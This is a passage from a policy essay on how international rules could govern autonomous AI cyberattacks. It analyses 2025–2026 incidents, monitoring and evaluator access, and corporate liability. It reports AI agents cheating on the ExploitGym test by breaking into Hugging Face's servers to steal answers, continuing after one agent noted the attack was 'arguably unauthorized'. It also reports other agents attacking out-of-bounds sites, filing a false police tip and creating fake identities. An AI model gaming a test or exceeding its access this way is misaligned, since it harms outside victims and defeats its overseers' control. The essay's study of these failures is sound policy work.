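OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the damage to an internal research model that was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol and never meant for release. It reports that between July 10 and 13, agents running on this model executed code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging platform. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data into a publicly readable dataset. On the way, an agent also took over part of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The incident also affected OpenAI's own research systems, but the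 company says it did not affect its customers' data.

The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that could not solve a task, and had a very large budget for trying, looked for the answers on other people's computers. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued.

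OpenAI had chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, more than six weeks earlier, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident, repaired the service and resumed the tests. The people handling that incident did not know what the other team had seen. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. Stone cites a New York Times report that employees had raised concerns about the monitoring of tests months earlier and that the company had ignored them.

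Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's alarms went off on July 19, the company connected them to Hugging Face the next day, and it told Hugging Face and the public on July 21. Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack at least three days before OpenAI, which was running the attackers.

Of the three rules, a duty on developers fits this case best, provided that it governs how companies run tests and not just whether they run them. It should require a working separation from outside systems, someone who reads the alerts from every team, and a way for an agent to give up on an impossible task. OpenAI reached similar conclusions afterwards and is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring, all of which a regulator could have asked for in June.

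A rule for deploying states again does not cover a private test. A home-state rule adds little, because Hugging Face is headquartered in New York and the accident was mostly domestic. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, decided not to sue for now and wanted the law changed instead.

The agents took credentials from servers in four hosting regions. If one of those regions was outside the United States, point 5 of the illustrative text would apply, since it covers a break-in to "a system in another country". The host country could then demand payment for a loss that fell mostly on an American company. A better draft would give the claim to the country whose residents or institutions suffered the loss, rather than the country where the server was located.

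### Stray agents at Anthropic and in a government laboratory

Anthropic had a similar problem. In the summer of 2026, it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three websites during testing. According to the Lowy Institute, attacks by Anthropic's agents continued for hours after the company's own logs showed that the target was out of bounds.

On October 9 Anthropic reported more cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and ordinary internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In July a small model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. The company called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. No law required the suspension, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

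Some incidents fall short of a break-in. Fortune (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board for tips on cheating in their tests. As far as is known, nobody lost money or secrets, but the people who run the site had to deal with it. A duty on developers can cover nuisances like this with little effort, by requiring the company to tell the owner and clean up. A duty on states would involve two governments, which is far out of proportion to the harm.

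A British case fits the three-way scheme less well. AISI was testing agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when the agents began to act against outsiders on the open internet. AAP's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reports that an agent created fake online identities to get into secure systems, and quotes AISI's description of "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations". Scientific American reports that the Mythos 5 agent carried out most of this activity, and that AISI had not expected anything so severe.

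AISI is part of the British government. It had chosen the task and was running the agents, so it was the party best placed to stop them. Under the ordinary law of state responsibility, what it does officially is Britain's act, and an injured country would not need to argue about control or due diligence. (Whether the agents broke any international rule is another matter.) All three rules handle the case badly as people usually word them:

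- A rule for developers would apply to Anthropic and OpenAI, which had built the models but were not running this test.
- A rule for deploying states would cover a state that attacks someone. British officials were running an experiment and had no wish to attack anybody.
- Point 5 of the illustrative text covers an agent "that a developer is running", and AISI is not a developer.

The duties of containment, warning and payment should fall on whoever runs the agent, whether a company, a university or a ministry. This matters more as governments take on more testing. Supporters of a red line want independent evaluators to examine every dangerous model before release, and each evaluator will need to run the model with its safeguards reduced.

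### Espionage with Claude Code

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a campaign of deliberate cyberattacks by a group it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets the Claude model write and run software for a user. It targeted roughly thirty organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

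Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from scouting a network to attacking it. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic's report contained too little technical detail for others to verify it.

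Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it worked out how far the operation extended, closed the accounts as it identified them, and told affected organisations and the authorities. The public learned about it two months later. Anthropic acted almost a year before the European Commission could enforce its rules on such models, and before California's law took effect. The case shows that a developer can end an operation by a foreign state, but it is weaker evidence for a legal duty, because this developer acted without one. A duty would matter more for a company with less interest in looking for such activity.

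Only a rule binding deploying states would have prohibited the sponsor from running the campaign, but the proposals now under discussion are too narrow. Sisson's proposal covers nuclear command systems and strategically important infrastructure, which might include a chemical manufacturer but probably not a technology company. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described a promise that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. That promise would have permitted the campaign, since a person approved the main steps. Even a broader ban would have been difficult to apply, because the evidence was on an American company's servers and sponsorship may not amount to state control.

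The home-state rule adds little, because the United States would owe compensation only if its poor supervision of Anthropic had made the attack possible and the attack had crossed the red line. Quietly copying files probably does not cross it.

Closing an account is also a limited penalty for a government, because the group could open new accounts elsewhere or switch to an open-weight model, which no developer could take away. Anthropic ended one campaign but probably had no influence on the decision to start the next.

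### Extortion by a criminal

Three months earlier, in August 2025, Anthropic had reported a campaign with no state behind it. A criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, and threatened to publish it unless they paid ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The criminal also used Claude to help choose which files to take, set ransom amounts based on the victims' finances, and draft the ransom notes. The campaign is a borderline example of an autonomous cyber operation because a person was clearly directing it and Anthropic gave no estimate of the automated share comparable to the 80 to 90 percent reported for the later campaign.

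Anthropic closed the accounts, built a new detector for this kind of activity and passed technical information to the authorities, but by then the criminal had the data. The victims could not have known that an AI model was involved, and the country where the criminal lived may not have known there was anyone to arrest. Only Anthropic could see the theft as it happened. Of the three rules, only a duty on developers to watch for misuse would have helped much here. A rule for deploying states doesn't cover a private thief, and under a home-state rule the victims would get compensation only if American supervision had been at fault.

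The duty to watch differs from the duty to hold back a model that has passed a capability threshold, which gets the most attention in debates about a red line. The extortion, the espionage, the Medicare breach and the Hugging Face intrusion all happened before OpenAI formally rated Astra as Critical on September 1, 2026. The Claude models of 2025 were far less capable than Astra, and a rule that applied only at the Critical level would not have covered any of these incidents. Monitoring of accounts and internal agents, isolated test machines and prompt warnings would have helped. Those more routine duties need a much lower threshold, or none. The high threshold may still be useful, since it is meant for attacks much worse than these.

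### What the public record leaves out

Almost everything known about these incidents comes from the companies whose models were involved, with exceptions such as Hugging Face's announcement of the attack on its systems and AISI's report on its tests. OpenAI chose when to tell Australia, and Anthropic chose which misuse to publish and how much detail to give. OpenAI has notified "dozens of third parties" about what its agents did, but most of those cases have not been discussed publicly the way Australia's has.

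The incidents that companies disclose probably make the rule for developers look better than it should, because they are attacks that developers could see on their own servers and usually end. When someone runs an open-weight model on rented machines, there may be no company that notices. When a military unit or an intelligence agency runs its own model, the people who know are under orders not to talk. The suspected Chinese operation of August 2026 that Booz Allen mentions is one of the few hints of such use, and outsiders cannot tell whose model it involved.

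Misuse reports are also biased because they cover only what companies count as misuse. Anthropic reported the Chinese group because it had broken the company's rules. A government customer that hacks a foreign network with a model licensed for that purpose breaks no rules, so it will not appear in a misuse report. American and allied operations are therefore likely to be missing from the record even if they are common. A government was behind NotPetya, which did more damage than all the incidents described here combined.

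The table shows how each rule would fit the cases that have become public, but it is a poor guide to how often each kind of case occurs.

| Incident | Who ran the agent | Rule for developers | Rule for deploying states | Rule for home states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations, reported August 2025 | A criminal | Helps: monitoring ended it, after the thefts | Does not apply | US pays only if poor supervision made it possible |
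| Espionage against about 30 targets, reported November 2025 | A group that Anthropic judged to be Chinese state-sponsored | Helps: monitoring ended it | Right party, but current proposals are too narrow and proof is difficult | US probably pays nothing |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI | Helps if it covers ordinary internal agents and sets a deadline for warnings | Does not apply | US warns Australia and pays for the investigation |
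| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | Fits best, if it governs how tests are run | Does not apply | Mostly a domestic American matter |
| Anthropic's stray agents, disclosed in 2026 | Anthropic | Helps | Does not apply | Matters only for break-ins abroad |
| AISI's tests, 2026 | The British government | Misses the party running the test | Applies only if it covers accidents in testing | Applies only if extended beyond developers |

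## What happens when the government is customer, licensor or partner

AISI, a government body, was running models built by private companies when its test agents began to act against outsiders. Governments also buy such models for their own operations, decide who else may have them, and hire companies to hack for them. In these cases the developer and the state work so closely that a rule binding only one of them may have little effect.

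### What developer laws leave out

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Under Article 2(3), this exemption covers any type of organisation, including private contractors. The Act's preamble gives two reasons: the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. The second reason is weak for hacking, because governments still disagree about which cyber operations international law forbids.

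Because the exclusion uses the word "exclusively", a system on general sale stays under the Act even if a defence ministry is one of the customers, but a system built only for intelligence agencies probably doesn't. The US military has used models of that kind, called Claude Gov, since March 2025. A lawyer could still argue that the exclusion covers only AI "systems" and that the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models apply to the underlying model.

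The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and its exemption is wider. A state that joins need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", as long as those activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also treats a company acting for a public authority much like the authority itself, so a firm that hacked for an intelligence service could share the exemption. California's SB 53 leaves out lawful federal activity.

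An international red line that copied these clauses would bind OpenAI when it sold a model to a bank, but not when it sold a special version to the Pentagon. Defenders of the exemptions can fairly say that few governments would have accepted the laws without them, and that a product safety law is a bad place to regulate spies. But another law then has to cover government use of the models, and there is no binding rule written for autonomous cyber operations.

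### What is known about American use

The US government has published its plans and some of its purchases. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, it promoted agentic AI and promised to "unleash the private sector" against adversary networks (quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss). In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* explains that the agreements made it possible to use the companies' models on classified systems, up to top secret.

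The best evidence on hacking is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which lists among the undisputed facts that by January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations. Anthropic, the developer best known for defying the Pentagon, refused only lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

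The evidence that an American agency has used a commercial model this way is weaker. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use, but it was unclear whether they were involved in active operations. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the Financial Times relied on anonymous sources and that nobody had confirmed whether Mythos was being used in offensive missions.

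*Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, summarises a related New York Times report from August. According to this summary, the NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos experimentally, both to test American military networks and to look for weak points in the infrastructure of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Looking for weak points may or may not involve breaking in.

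Officials have been more open about tests on American systems. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) quotes the head of the NSA as saying that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Constantin's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) reports a US official's explanation that this was a test of the government's own defences, not an outside attack.

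The claim that the NSA has used Mythos against foreign networks therefore rests on two newspapers' unnamed sources. It is plausible, since Anthropic's policy allowed such use, but the accounts do not show how much the model did by itself. If NSA staff used Mythos to find a flaw and carried out the intrusion themselves, the operation was not autonomous.

Even so, the reported arrangement would pose a problem for a developer rule. Anthropic's engineers would be adapting a dangerous model for a user with good reason to want fewer safeguards, and a national security exemption would put their work outside the rule. A rule for deploying states would cover the operation but probably not the engineers.

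### Private firms that hack for the government

A memorandum that President Trump issued on August 12, 2026 documents the private programme, which lets vetted American companies attack foreign criminal groups under government control. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) contains the text, apart from a classified annex.

A company first proposes an operation, perhaps using threat information from its commercial clients. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, review the proposal together and must approve it in writing before the company acts. They can authorise surveillance operations, in which the company secretly enters a system to collect information, and effects operations, in which it disrupts, damages or destroys systems or data.

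The directors may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law. It is unclear from the published text whether someone more senior could. A company that finds it has gone beyond its approval must stop and tell the government. The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks its contract.

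These safeguards mostly protect Americans. The memorandum gives three examples of an operation going too far: hitting a US person, a system in the United States, and a system that a US person controls. A company that wrecked a hospital's server in Portugal by mistake would have to tell the US government, but the published text doesn't require the government to tell Portugal.

The definition of a target is also broad. A foreign group qualifies unless it is part of a foreign government or works "wholly" under the direction of one, and officials are to assume that it doesn't unless clear intelligence shows that it does. A gang that takes only some of its orders from Russian intelligence would therefore be a permitted target, and Russia might see an attack on the gang as an attack on itself.

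The memorandum does not mention AI, so, as Just Security points out, it does not exclude AI agents. It requires written approval for each operation but not for each step, so a company could get one approval and let an agent choose the steps. The article proposes testing such agents on realistic simulated networks first, building in a way to stop them, keeping tamper-proof logs, and limiting them to fewer targets. The directors had 60 days, until October 11, to write the operating procedures. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS soon after the memorandum, warned that the policy lacked details that would "make or break the effort".

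There is a decent case for the programme. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts American consumers' reported losses to such crime at more than $20.8 billion in 2025, and many of the criminals live where the local police will not arrest them. Under the memorandum, companies also act "exclusively" on the government's behalf and under its supervision, which would make it very hard for the United States to deny that their attacks were its own acts.

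The programme is open to large companies, so an AI developer could apply to join. If accepted, the developer would be using its own model to run the agent on the state's behalf. A rule that binds developers but has a security exemption would allow this, while a rule that binds deploying states would hold the US government to the red line whichever company it hired.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best available test of whether a developer can hold a red line against its own government, even though it concerned weapons and surveillance rather than cyberattacks. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the remaining two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous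 warfare and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law.

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He threatened either to designate it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats seem inconsistent, since one treats the company as a security risk and the other as essential to security. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

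Negotiations continued anyway. On March 4, the day the formal notice arrived, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said "we are very close here".

The California court found that Anthropic could not technically enforce the two written limits, see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. If the military had used Claude to surveil Americans, the company would probably have learned about it from press reports.

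Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in two courts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the appeals court's reasoning.

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law for sensitive military computer systems | A 2018 law on security risks in federal supply chains |
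| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation stands, by two votes to one |

The rulings conflict less than the results suggest, since the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. The courts disagree mainly about why the Pentagon acted. The California judge pointed out that the government went on negotiating with Anthropic and discussing work on Mythos, which it would hardly have done with a company it suspected of sabotage. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech but found that the refusal,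 not the advocacy, had caused the exclusion.

The appeals ruling could conflict with a red line on hacking that binds developers. Anthropic argued that it had no remote switch in the military's copies of Claude. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reasoning, a developer that trained a military model to refuse autonomous attacks might become a supply-chain risk by doing so, even though a developer rule would require such training. One law could then require the safeguard while another allowed the government to blacklist the company for having it, unless Congress exempted safeguards that the law requires.

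Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law covered only deceptive and intentionally subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same treatment.

Neither ruling is likely to be final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*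 (2026), expected the government to appeal the California decision.

The military has been just as inconsistent. Antipov reports that in mid-July the Air Force told large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by September 1. A month later, a new instruction allowed contractors to leave them in place for the time being.

Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could still buy from other vendors, as the California court said. A developer can decline to help its government cross a red line, but it can't stop the government from crossing it with a competitor's model. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns.

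Domestic law may offer a way to bind deploying states. The Pentagon demanded access for every *lawful* purpose and argued that private companies should not decide what those purposes are. If Congress made it unlawful for American agencies to run autonomous attacks against, say, nuclear command systems, the Pentagon's standard contract would no longer permit them, whichever company supplied the model. A treaty might not be enough by itself, because American courts do not treat every treaty as domestic law.

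### The June order and the access framework

On June 12, 2026, a few months after the administration fought limits on its own use of AI, the Commerce Department issued the export-control order described earlier, which barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States because American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, even inside the country. American customers presumably lost access as well because Anthropic had no quick way to check the nationality of millions of people. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

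While the order was in force, Csernatoni and Pawlak concluded that European users could not treat an American developer's safety commitments as a stable substitute for their own controls. The order supports their conclusion, because a hospital in Lyon that used Fable 5 to check its network would have lost access overnight and could not have appealed to anyone in France.

An executive order from the same month created a gentler "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. That seems right, because a company that had just seen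 Anthropic lose two products for almost three weeks would think carefully before refusing a voluntary request.

Supporters of a home-state rule get half of what they want from the framework, since the government sees dangerous models early and can apparently persuade companies to hold them back. They also want a public standard, which the framework lacks. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Other countries cannot tell what the government tests for, or what it does when a model is very good at hacking. It might ask for a delay so that defenders can repair their systems, or let the NSA use the model before potential targets can prepare. No public evidence shows that the NSA has been given such early use, but as far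 as outsiders can see, nothing in the framework rules it out.

The framework also has a large gap. Antipov notes that the new safety check covers closed frontier models but not open models, including Chinese ones.

### China's draft export list

China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls on October 16, 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft list of 23 technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict Chinese companies' deployment of listed models overseas. It would not cover foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports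 of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

The American order and the Chinese draft differ most on remote use:

| | US order of June 2026 | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | One company | Any exporter of a listed technology |
| Foreigners using a model over the internet | Blocked | Allowed |
| Open-weight models | Not covered, since both models were closed | Simplified licensing, with an exemption for technology already public |
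| The government's own use | No limit | No limit |

Under the Chinese draft, a criminal abroad could still rent time on a listed model, but the developer could see the account and close it. The American order cut off foreign hospitals as well as foreign criminals.

The draft is more promising on open-weight models, which the American framework does not cover. If publishing a new model's parameters counts as an export, as the provision on simplified licensing implies, Chinese officials would decide whether to allow each release. This is close to point 4 of the illustrative treaty text, under which a home state decides whether a developer may publish. The effect depends on what "simplified" means in practice, because the provision would not stop any releases if officials approved every application automatically.

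### Control for whose benefit

These events can be read as support for binding home states. The United States disabled two leading models with a single order, and China is building a permanent licensing system, even though governments often describe AI companies as too fast and too technical to supervise. A government with such powers cannot easily tell an injured country that its developers were beyond its control. The June order also weakens the objection that a home-state rule would take decades to build, since Washington improvised much of the machinery in a month.

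A more pessimistic reading is that governments will use this control to keep the capability for themselves. The June order cut off foreigners, while the NSA, as far as is known, kept its access. The Pentagon punished a supplier for imposing two narrow limits. The private hacking programme run by the Justice and Homeland Security departments is designed for attacks abroad. The laws that restrict developers in Europe and California do not cover security work.

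Some of that evidence has an innocent explanation. Denying foreigners access to Mythos also keeps it from foreign criminals, and the NSA's tests found weaknesses that the government needed to repair. By June, according to Csernatoni and Pawlak, Anthropic had extended defenders' early access to Mythos to 150 more organisations in fifteen countries. A government that wanted to keep the model to itself would probably have stopped that.

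The two readings are compatible, because the first is about what governments can do and the second is about what they want. The first is close to proven, while the second is a reasonable suspicion that is stronger for the Pentagon than for the Commerce Department, whose order lasted less than three weeks.

Some people would accept a government monopoly on hacking agents. States already reserve missiles and nerve agent research for themselves or ban them, and a government can be deterred in ways that an anonymous gang cannot. Limiting hacking agents to a few governments might well be safer than letting everyone have them. But a government monopoly would not have prevented NotPetya, and a country with neither the models nor a say in the rules would have little reason to help enforce a red line that protected the large powers' advantage.

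A developer rule with a security exemption would lead towards that monopoly, even if unintentionally, because it would restrict every lawful user except the state. To prevent this, the rule could forbid developers from supplying a model without safeguards to any government that had not accepted the red line for its own forces. That could work for foreign customers, because the home state would have its own reasons to enforce it. It would work less well against the home state, which can rewrite the contract, blacklist the company or, as Hegseth threatened, compel it to supply the model.

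## How a breach would be detected and punished

A red line deters nobody if breaches stay hidden, and the chance of detecting one depends heavily on whom the rule binds. Outsiders can test a developer's model before anyone misuses it, and the developer's servers record what the model does. When a state hacks in secret, investigators must start from whatever traces the attacker left on the victim's machines. A home state's compliance is partly public, since anyone can read its statutes, but a government can withhold the rest, as the US government has with its access framework.

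| Who must obey | What a breach might be | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Skipping a test, releasing a model without the required safeguards, losing control of an agent | The model itself and the developer's logs |
| Deploying state | Attacking with an agent when no person approved the steps | The victim's network and the attacker's secret files |
| Home state | Failing to license, inspect, warn or pay | Public laws, and records that the regulator and the developer hold |

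### Evaluators inside the companies

A developer's logs are much better evidence if somebody outside the company can read them. Two leading developers began allowing this in the autumn of 2026. On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had much the same access as employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

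OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from mid-November, names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR has less authority than a bank examiner, who works for a regulator and has a legal right to be in the bank. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and no American law obliges either company to continue. The SAFE AI Act, one of the drafts before Congress, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

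Six people also cannot read everything. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of runs, so an evaluator's time is better spent checking whether the company's monitors catch violations and whether staff act on the alerts. Evaluators with an employee's access also see only what employees can see. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks its models to do, so METR's staff presumably can't either. Their access therefore helps enforce a rule on developers but is of almost no use in enforcing one on deploying states.

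Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. On October 9 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that all three dispute this account. One of them, Tomek Korbak, recalled being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, a law that relied on outside evaluators would need to specify what staff may tell them.

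After Anthropic reported more stray agents in October, the White House ordered the leading developers to disclose every known incident immediately and to help repair any damage. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, describes the order as the closest the Trump administration had come to a mandate.

That order is weak because it covers only "known" cases. Anthropic apparently found the October cases only when it reviewed old logs months later. Victims may not notice either. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's summer disclosure had not detected the activity themselves. Any duty to disclose therefore needs to include searching the logs.

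### Combining what different companies see

Suppose a criminal uses a commercial model to steal files from a shipping firm. The developer can see the requests but often can't tell whether the break-in worked. The firm's network security provider sees files leaving for an unfamiliar server, but not the model. The company that protects the firm's laptops sees which program ran on which machine, but can't tell whether an AI was directing it.

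The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (July 2026) proposes to combine these partial views. The Forum brings together governments, companies and campaigners, and its new network, INTAiC, includes AI laboratories, security firms and public agencies. INTAiC's members would contribute to a yearly AI-Cyber Threat Index, first due in November 2026. The network also plans to brief diplomats, including those in the UN's Global Mechanism.

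The plan would be of little use for proving a particular breach, because contributors choose what to share and the index is a periodic summary instead of a live exchange of evidence. The Forum expects to learn more about how threats are changing than about whether AI was behind any single attack. Governments could still use that information to judge whether a red line was working, for instance by checking whether autonomous attacks became rarer after it took effect.

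Security firms have no common standard yet for marking an incident as AI-related, and they need one before anyone can count such attacks. The Forum distinguishes assistive use, where a person directs every step, agentic use, where a person sets the aim and checks in, and fully autonomous use, which it says remains uncommon in real attacks. Negotiators could reasonably borrow these categories, but they would need to decide how often a person must check in for use to count as agentic.

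Some attackers, including most users of open-weight models, will escape all of this. Resellers also pool commercial accounts opened under false names, so the developer's logs may lead only to the reseller.

The essay *The Agents are Escaping* points out that it took ten days to learn whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, even though they belonged to a major company that came forward. Nobody is likely to come forward for an agent that a criminal or an intelligence service built on an open-weight model.

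### Can prosecutors charge a company for its agent's break-in?

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a person who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to enter another company's systems would commit a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law. When an AI agent does the same thing unprompted, its developer may have committed no crime. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to change the law.

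Cohen and colleagues, who are lawyers at a firm that defends companies in such cases, think prosecutors could succeed under existing law. One clause of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor could argue that a company recklessly ignored a known risk if it told a capable model to exploit software flaws, turned off the model's safeguards and left it able to reach the internet.

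They cite two precedents. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction. In 2021 a federal court in Georgia found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent against Porsche, even though the company did not intend the damage its remote software update caused. A June 2026 executive order tells the attorney general to prioritise action against people who use AI to break into computers.

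The recklessness clause is of limited help because recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the prosecutor must still show that the company *intentionally* accessed somebody else's computer. Morris wrote a program to enter other people's machines, and Porsche meant to send the update, but OpenAI wanted its agents to stay inside the test.

A company's criminal intent cannot come from its software. American law holds a corporation responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work for its benefit, while English law bases corporate liability on the actions of senior managers. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* explains that both require a human with a guilty mind. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* adds that American prosecutors have to identify specific employees who had the wrongful intent.

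Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company would have to be "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and go ahead anyway. That is a demanding version of recklessness, which usually means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk, so prosecutors might have a better chance on that element than Calo suggests. They would still have to prove intentional access.

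A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity provides an example of stronger evidence. Amazon told Perplexity to stop accessing its systems, but Perplexity allegedly continued and evaded the technical blocks. *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, reports that a federal judge found "strong evidence" of a Computer Fraud and Abuse Act violation and ordered Perplexity to stop, although an appeals court put the order on hold. In that case, people had decided to access the systems.

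The nearest equivalent for a stray agent would be a laboratory that learned its agents were breaking into outside systems and ran the same test again unchanged. OpenAI came close to this before the Hugging Face intrusion, but the people who resumed the tests did not know what another team had seen. Calo thinks it "shouldn't be so hard" to prove that somebody could have anticipated such an incident now that the first ones have happened. That may help a prosecutor somewhat with the next accident, but it would help an injured company much more in a civil case, which requires no proof of a guilty mind.

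### Who pays under negligence and under strict liability

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt American law covers rogue agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets victims sue, but only over a violation of the act, so they face the same problem with intent.

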